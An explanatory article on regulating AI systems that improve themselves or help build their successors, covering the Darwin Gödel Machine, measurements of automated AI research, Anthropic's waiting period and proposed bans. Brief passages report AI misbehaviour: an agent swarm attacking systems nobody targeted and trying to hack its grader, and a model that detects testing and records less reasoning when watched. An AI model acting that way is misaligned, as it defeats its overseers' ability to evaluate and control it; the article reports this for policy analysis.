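# Regulating AI that writes and modifies its own code on cloud infrastructure

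## Software that rewrites itself, and the points where a rule could reach it

Regulation of AI that writes and modifies its own code covers the laws, bills and company commitments that would limit how AI systems change themselves or help build their successors. The worry behind it was already present in 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than a person would start an "intelligence explosion". Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) recount this prediction in *When AI Builds AI*, the record of an expert workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Good's idea was speculation for sixty years, but by 2026 AI wrote most of the new code at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and legislators and companies had proposed bans, licenses, waiting periods and reporting duties. Most of this AI development runs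 in large data centers, many owned by cloud providers, which rent out computing power, so several of the proposals target hardware rather than code.

### Four kinds of self-modification

Self-modifying software changes its own code, settings or learned parameters while in use. Nearly every computer runs software that fits this definition. Web browsers, for example, rely on just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine instructions as it runs and swap in faster versions of the parts that run most often. An automatic update overwrites a program's own files. Neither worries anyone in this debate, but a loosely worded ban would cover both.

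An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Because the scaffold is a set of text files, an agent that can edit files can change its own scaffold without changing the model.

A model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to store what the model learns, can also change. Developers of the common chatbots generally freeze these before release, and what looks like learning in a conversation is mostly the model rereading stored text. A model that kept training while it worked would change itself more deeply than an agent that adds a new file editor, and no reviewer could read the change line by line.

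The case that matters most to the companies and their critics is a model writing the training code for its successor. Strictly speaking, this is one model helping to make another, not a model modifying itself. The general practice is called automated AI research, in which AI systems do the coding, experiments and analysis that go into new models. If the better models then help to build the next ones, the loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the extreme case, full RSI, a model builds its successor with no human involvement.

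Companies define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for a system that develops its successor fully autonomously, which they write has not happened yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies it to any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. A ban on RSI would prohibit much of OpenAI's daily work if it used OpenAI's definition, but nothing Anthropic does today if it used Anthropic's.

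### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a well-documented example of an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The name goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are out of reach in practice. Another tool sounds like an improvement to a coding agent, for instance, but it may only confuse the model. Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof and put a test in its place. Their program begins with one simple agent, which has a command line and a file editor and runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. It then repeats a cycle:

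1. The program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. High scorers have better odds, as do agents with few offspring, and no agent's odds ever fall to zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code it gets fifty more, and on the main benchmark the strongest agents get a further 140.
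5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores worse than its parent. The program discards the rest.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, up from 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains came from mundane changes: viewing a file by line instead of whole, replacing a single string of text, and making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose among them.

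Two comparisons suggest that the loop contributed to the improvement. When the researchers had the original agent make all modifications, progress tapered off early. When they removed the archive and always built on the newest version, one bad change held back every later version. The archive mattered because performance dipped twice along the winning agent's line of descent.

The gains also transferred easily to another model, which is more awkward for a regulator. When the researchers moved the finished scaffold onto a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original scaffold on the same model. The improvement was a set of files that anyone could copy, and Zhang and colleagues put their code online. A run also took only about two weeks, so an office that had to approve each version would have received a new one roughly every four hours.

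The system still had firm limits. The model's parameters never changed, since retraining would have taken too much computing. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Each agent ran in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, with a time limit, and the archive kept a full record of every change. The researchers found no harmful behavior.

Later systems have loosened some of this. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the promise of all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rebuilds its tools during a task instead of between tests. Hyperagents goes further and, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), makes the modification procedure itself editable, a part that Zhang and colleagues had largely held fixed.

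The frozen model is the harder limit to remove, and better models have so far improved performance more than better scaffolds have. Favaro and Clark report that models' scores on SWE-bench rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. That progress comes from the companies that train frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

### Automated AI research in late 2026

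Developers use new models inside the company before releasing them, and some models are never released. Nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from this internal deployment, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish.

Anthropic has published the most quoted numbers. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. It is, if anything, conservative, because other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

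Output per engineer is a less reliable measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to convert the eightfold figure into research output. Under every economic model he used, he estimated that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was about a fourfold gain, which the company suspects is also somewhat high.

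Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also measured how well AI does on experiments. In one recurring test, Claude must speed up a program that trains a small model. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another project, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

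There is less evidence that AI models can choose the next step in research well. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour, and its best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

METR's measurements come from outside the companies and cover many models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that the model completes half the time. The hours measure the task's difficulty, not the model's running time. METR's earlier results, as Anthropic summarizes them, put the horizon at about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in March 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a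 year later, doubling roughly every four months. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, and the exponential growth continued on work with checkable answers. Models did worse on tasks without checkable answers. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported.

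For METR's other study that month, researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the real factor might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, which grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

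The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as ruling out faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train AI, as an alternative explanation for the acceleration. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, employees rated themselves around twelve times as productive with the newest internal model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

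Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the study and removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. METR also said its factor of two could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and the earlier growth used as the baseline may have been unusually slow.

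OpenAI's figures are lower. Its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Work that looks complete can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

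### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

The case for rapid acceleration starts from how AI research is done. Favaro and Clark argue that great ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, made by scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. They add that models are already good at this, and that even if models never acquire a researcher's judgment, each researcher can steer far more work than before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* extrapolates from METR's estimate to full RSI in less than a year, though he calls the extrapolation naive. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it said that it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

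The standard counterargument is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding were three quarters of AI research and became eight times faster, research as a whole would go 2.9 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would make it at most four times as fast, because the other quarter of the work would take as long as before. Anthropic has already seen this effect, as human review of code has become a bottleneck there.

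AI performance on real work also seems to lag behind benchmark results. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on time horizons with OpenAI's internal data. It finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities have accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training by trial and reward works best.

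Another limit is that progress gets harder as the easy gains run out, for people and for machines. The 52-fold speed-up at Anthropic began from code with plenty of room for improvement. METR gave agents a similar problem, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already made 77 rounds of improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two of six models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5%. Stronger models have come out since. Human contributors needed about 16 hours for each percent.

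Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns this into a condition for when the loop amplifies itself. His reproduction number works like the one for an epidemic:

*R* = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that benefit that survives review, testing and integration into the next model. σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. With *a* = 2 and σ = 1, a company that passes on 40% of the benefit has *R* = 0.8, and each advance leads to a smaller one. At 60% it has *R* = 1.2, and advances compound until σ rises enough to stop them. An advance cannot grow by more than a factor of *R* in one development cycle, however fast the research runs.

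Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of whether *R* is above 1. Heavy spending can produce it with *R* below 1, and a company can pass 1 without any visible jump. Burtsev also shows that several companies can pass the threshold together, through shared tools and published results, while each on its own stays below it. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to determine the value of *R*. Toner and colleagues found no consensus at their workshop on whether progress would accelerate or level off. They doubted that new data would settle the matter, because each camp interprets the data using its own assumptions about how research works.

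### Data centers, rented and owned

A developer can write a scaffold on a laptop, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips, linked closely enough to work as one machine, and the power and cooling to run them. Automated AI research needs additional chips to run the agents and the experiments they launch. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used $23,000 or more. Favaro and Clark expect that under full RSI, the pace of progress will depend on compute and how efficiently the systems use it, and hardly at all on human labor.

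Whether another company has records of an AI developer's work depends on who owns the chips. When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has its account details, its bills, and a log of which machines ran and for how long. The provider does not normally look at what the customer's code does, but it can cut the customer off. A developer with its own data center has no outside provider that keeps these records or can cut it off. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own buildings, so a duty on cloud providers to report large customers would leave Google reporting on itself.

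Small groups often rent access to a finished model instead. Zhang and colleagues did this, running the self-rewriting agent themselves and sending all its requests to models on the model developers' machines. In such cases, the model's developer is better placed than any data center operator to notice what the agent is doing.

### What a rule could take hold of

Proponents of restriction name two main risks, and participants at Toner and colleagues' workshop affirmed both. As AI did more of the research on AI, people would understand and control that research less, and they would have less time to react to its results. In the worst case, a developer's systems would improve very quickly in secret, and the public would learn of it only when those systems started to act in the world. Favaro and Clark add that today's rare cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not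 intend, could compound as models build their successors. The workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely such outcomes are, but broadly agreed that they are possible and that preparation should start now.

A rule against these risks has to take hold of the activity, of the developer or its model, or of the compute.

A rule on the activity bans AI from writing or modifying its own code, or allows it only under certain conditions, such as approval before a model writes training code. This kind of rule addresses the danger most directly, but it needs a legal definition that separates a research agent from a software update. Breaches would also be hard to detect because they would look like ordinary work on a company's private servers.

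Rules on the developer or the model are easier to target, because the few companies that train frontier models are well known. Such rules can require these companies to file reports, admit outside inspectors or hold back a new model from internal deployment. The weak point of these rules is evidence, since even when METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, the public could not see most of what METR relied on. The rules also would not cover a small group that improves a scaffold around somebody else's model.

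Large installations of chips and power lines are hard to hide, and a law can set a compute threshold above which duties apply. But a chip that answers customers' questions looks much like one that runs research agents. In Burtsev's basic model, less compute slows progress without changing *R*, so a self-amplifying loop would keep amplifying itself, only more slowly. Slow human review of AI-written work lowers χ and can bring *R* below 1. A waiting period between one model and the next lengthens the cycle without changing *R*.

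## Anthropic's waiting period before a new model may help build the next

Anthropic adopted a waiting period on November 30, 2026. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. In the essay that announced the rule, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a law that would initially make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days.

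### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's second essay on the subject in eleven weeks, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

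His answer was pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Current models offer plenty to study. He argued that if slowing down gave companies an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it for alignment, the risk would fall greatly.

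*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns this into an outline for a law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company). It would also block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities, and set a speed limit, in the form of the waiting period, to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

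Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum, with full RSI at the far end. He does not object to AI companies using models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips or to write code that filters data, as they have for years. He wants a limit somewhere in between, and the waiting period sets it by date instead of by task. A significantly more capable model could not help improve future frontier models until the 60 to 90 days were over, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

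He compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. Even a short delay, he says, keeps a new model from starting work on the next one as soon as it is finished. People would have time to study it first. If testers found in the second week that the model cheated on its tasks, it would not yet have written any of its successor's training code.

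At the same time, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety and security work falls short by January. In the meantime, the company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that it also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic has put general release of new frontier models on hold until the filters that catch misuse improve.

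According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic may lengthen the 14-day wait or drop it, and it has loosened its safety policy before. Chief science officer Jared Kaplan explained that earlier change by saying that if competitors pressed ahead, it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training on its own (Fortune, 2026).

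Kaplan's reasoning also supports putting the wait into law. Every week a company waits, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. Rodriguez adds in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows for this pressure by letting the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

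### How much a wait slows the loop

Suppose that each model builds the next, that building takes *B* days, and that a finished model must wait *W* days before it may start. Then the number of generations that fit in a year is at most

365 / (*B* + *W*).

If building takes 30 days, about 12 generations fit with no wait, 8 with a 14-day wait, 4 with 60 days and 3 with 90. The 30 days are an assumption about a highly automated future, not a measurement. Other build times give these numbers of complete generations per year:

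| Days to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 52 | 17 | 5 | 3 |

The wait matters more as the loop gets faster. A 14-day wait adds 12% to a four-month cycle but triples a one-week cycle. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only four generations a year, so the comparison with a control rod is fair. This cap could matter because, if Burtsev's reproduction number *R* is 1.2, an advance could grow about ninefold over 12 generations but only about twofold over four.

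The formula overstates the effect, however, above all because the previous model keeps working during the wait. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and the existing version will go on writing it while the new one sits out its 14 days. If research runs *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the old model needs *W* days for work that the new one would have done in *W*/*s*. The wait then costs only

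*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days. With a new model that makes research 20% faster, a 60-day wait costs 10 days and a 14-day wait a little over two. A model that doubled the speed of research would lose 30 of the 60 days.

Anthropic can also start training another model during the waiting period, because its rule limits only what the new model may do. A company could make larger improvements with fewer models, which would make the number of generations a poor measure of progress.

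Fuller simulations include the work the older model does during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI takeoff from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In their simulations, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are this short because the best model already in use is only slightly less capable than the new one.

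Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The figures are medians of wide distributions. Those for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modeling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

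The pretraining delay has even less effect in this model. Lifland estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The delay happens once, and research continues throughout, whereas the 14-day wait would recur with each new model. Amodei calls the six weeks very substantial, but he is comparing them with the gap between leading US companies, which is rarely more than a few months, so the delay could take away much of a company's lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

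By these estimates, the longer wait of 60 to 90 days per model would add about four or five months, unless the agency used its power to extend the period. That is well short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

### When the clock starts, and what stays allowed

To enforce a wait, a regulator would have to know when training ended. Pretraining leads into reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, and developers often keep adjusting a model after they start using it. A company that counted from the end of pretraining could still be finishing the model for much of the 60 days. If it counted from the last adjustment, it could use an unfinished version for research before the wait began.

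A law could close both gaps by banning research use as soon as any version outperforms the existing models, and by starting the waiting period only when the parameters stop changing. Small updates would still be a problem, because a model under regular maintenance might never become available for research if every update restarted the waiting period. But if minor updates did not count, a company could reach the next frontier in a series of steps, each too small to trigger a wait. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" does not define this threshold.

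The exemption for safety work is harder to enforce than the waiting period itself. To make its models better aligned, Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments, which are the simulated tasks a model practices on. The same data and tasks also teach a model most of what it can do, so a new model that worked on them in its first week would be doing both safety and capability research. Security work raises the same problem, because Claude is helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and better internal software can speed up every later experiment.

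A stricter rule could exempt only a short list of uses, such as testing the new model and searching for security holes, and treat anything that enters the next model's training as capability research, whatever its purpose. This would delay some useful safety work.

Anthropic, at least, already keeps records that could reveal a breach. It can trace most of its new code to Claude, and in September it published figures on its research. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* summarizes them. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering. Claude led 26% of research and development tasks, up from none in February, with people only supervising and giving general directions. Around 6% of research and development computing went to safety.

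A company that can compile such figures knows roughly what its agents are doing and can sort its research by purpose. An inspector could search the logs for agents that ran on the new model and changed training code before day 14. A jump in the share of computing labeled as safety work during each wait would suggest that researchers were relabeling their projects. The labels need checking, though, because a version of Claude graded the tasks before people reviewed the results.

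Subtler breaches would not show up in the logs. A researcher could ask the new model for ideas during a safety test and then type them up by hand, or data that the model generated for an exempt project could end up in the next model's training data.

Few people outside Anthropic could see any of this. A cloud provider's logs would not normally record which model wrote a piece of code. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic has begun to let them in. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that these evaluators have had less access than employees because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that written risk assessments would catch a company that wanted to game them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps another as its working policy. The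 14-day rule is voluntary, so no agency is responsible for acting on a breach. Under Amodei's proposed law, the government could block a model's internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk.

### Critics who want more than a short wait

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, called the proposed waits "too fast". Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, and that the industry could still get dangerously close to full RSI. The design of the wait supports him, because it doesn't limit how much of the work a model may do once the 90 days are over. After that, only another part of the law, such as the government's power to block a model, could stop full RSI, which Amodei says the speed limit is meant to prevent.

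In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six of the shorter, 14-day waits would add 84 days. He assumes, in Anthropic's favor, that no progress happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock, who assume research continues during the waits, arrived at less than half that delay.

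Häggström objects on moral grounds that Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt one alone. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. The obvious reply is Kaplan's argument that a company that waits alone may only hand the lead to one that does not. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But Anthropic has just accepted a six-week delay on its own, so this reply does not explain why Anthropic chose 14 days instead of, say, 30.

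Lifland likes the idea of waiting periods and would make them longer. He disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety needs, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China allows. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also at the AI Futures Project, object to regulating models one at a time. Westover (2026) sets out the argument in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Under such a scheme, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe, or stop until it has dealt with their concerns. But nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would make unprincipled judgments under heavy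 pressure to let progress continue, and companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. Blocking only dangerous models also wouldn't stop thieves from stealing a company's methods before it had built such a model.

Rodriguez's account of OpenAI's Astra release illustrates the problem. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had said they could not determine whether it was safe.

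This criticism applies much more strongly to Amodei's capability thresholds and his plan for blocking unsafe models than to the waiting period, because a fixed number of days requires no verdict on whether a model is safe. Westover proposes a longer waiting period as a stopgap, under which developers could not use any model made in the past six months for AI research. With a 30-day build time, the simple formula would then allow one generation a year.

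The agency still has to use judgment when it decides whether to extend a wait. Lifland accepts that disputes over such decisions are unavoidable, but still prefers giving the government the power to block models over letting companies weigh the public's risks for themselves. A long default wait that the agency could shorten would at least put the burden of persuasion on the company.

### The case against any legal speed limit

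Other critics do not want the government to set the pace of AI development. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expects the rules to let incumbents shut out newcomers, because only companies with large legal teams could afford to comply.

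Amodei's outline has partial answers. It covers only companies at or near the frontier, so a startup that makes videos would not have to wait. Decisions to block a model would follow a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secretive judgments. But a new company that reached the frontier would face the same wait as Anthropic with less income to support it, and Amodei sets no limit on how long the agency could extend the wait.

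Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives. When the company raised the idea of a slowdown in June, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of racing ahead while asking the government to save the public from Anthropic itself. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, called the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of a stock market listing. Anthropic's November steps weaken Marcus's criticism but do not settle it, since Amodei now speaks of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says that Anthropic's lobbying has contradicted its essays.

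The most serious practical objection is that other developers will not slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A US law would bind Google, but not Chinese developers. Amodei puts the US lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a 60-to-90-day wait delayed US progress by three and a half to five months, as Lifland estimates for the later of his two milestones, it would use up about 30% to 80% of such a lead.

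That calculation assumes that China keeps its present pace. Westover thinks the lead is larger than it looks, because much Chinese progress follows American work and would slow along with it. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips. Neither gives a figure for how much China would slow, and how much of the lead would be lost by waiting depends heavily on it.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, would rather open up self-improvement than slow it. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he argues that a company worried about RSI should stop using its own top-ranked model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He says the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and no company could get far ahead of the rest. The first claim looks wrong, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. Anthropic's rule doesn't address the second concern, that one company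 could get far ahead, because its researchers may use a new frontier model to help build the next one from day 15, while the general release of such models remains on hold.

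## The Human Control Over AI Act: a ban on self-improvement until an agency approves it

Representative Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley Democrat, wants to ban self-improving AI until a federal agency approves it. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would let a new model help build the next one after 60 to 90 days. Khanna announced the Human Control Over AI Act in late September 2026, but only a summary is public, and he does not appear to have introduced the bill yet. On December 4 he called for a global pause on recursive self-improvement (RSI). IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that speech but does not mention the bill.

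### What Khanna proposes

*Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's summary, which Khanna first gave to CNBC. The bill would ban recursively self-improving models and models that, without a person's involvement, alter their central goals or the mechanisms that contain them and shut them down. Both bans would stay in force until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had also approved the activity.

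The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license the training and deployment of models, set standards for testing and kill switches, and regulate the advanced chips these companies use. Independent auditors inside each company would report to the agency, which would probably learn of most breaches from them.

Employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and for knowingly deploying an unauthorized system. Disabling a safeguard is easier to prove than illegal self-improvement, because it is a specific act that usually leaves a trace. But engineers also switch off logging for ordinary reasons, such as speeding up a test. It is unclear whether the bill would excuse them, or whether anyone would be guilty if an AI agent switched off logging without being told to.

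Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. In principle, insurers would charge careless companies more. But insurers set prices largely from past losses, and there is no record of losses from an AI catastrophe. When Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, it capped what reactor operators could owe after an accident. The insurance requirement also starts at release, so a model used only for internal research would apparently need no coverage, even though recursive self-improvement would happen during that research.

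Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Michigan, made a similar proposal during the 2026 campaign. His plan would ban RSI and create a Cabinet-level agency that could inspect AI labs, block releases, and order a pause or shutdown after an attack by an AI system, according to Common Dreams. It would also require companies to report safety breaches and would protect whistleblowers, who might know about violations missing from a company's logs. His plan goes further than Khanna's ban by pausing all advanced AI development until the agency exists.

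### How a license works for aircraft and drugs

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approach approval regulation, meaning that a company must show that its product is safe before the government lets it go ahead. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the nonprofits Khanna consulted. The paper's models include aircraft certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both work in roughly five steps:

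1. The company applies. An aircraft maker submits a design, while a drug developer submits laboratory and animal results with a plan for human trials.
2. The company gathers evidence. The aircraft maker runs ground and flight tests, and the drug developer tests its drug on progressively larger groups of people.
3. The agency approves the product under conditions. An aircraft's type certificate covers one design, and the maker needs a production certificate to build copies. A drug's approval covers particular uses and doses.
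4. Inspectors visit factories, and companies report accidents or side effects.
5. The agency can suspend or withdraw its approval. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes.

An AI license could follow the same pattern. For example, the agency might approve one training run on isolated machines and require another license before the company used the finished model in research. Drug approval is the closer model because the FDA controls experiments on people long before a drug goes on sale, and the danger from self-improvement also comes before release.

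However, both systems depend on the product staying the same. Every aircraft of a certified type must match the approved design, and a drug's active ingredient does not change after approval. But AI developers keep adjusting a model and its scaffold, and the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours. Aviation law partly addresses this problem by treating a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for airworthiness. An AI agency could write a similar rule for updates, but it would have to measure each update's effect first, and changes that look minor can matter a lot. The Darwin Gödel Machine's mundane edits to its own tools tripled the score of a model that had not been used to develop those edits.

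Getting evidence of safety is an even bigger problem. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, but there is no comparable method for showing that a frontier model is safe. About half the time, OpenAI's Astra could detect that it was being tested.

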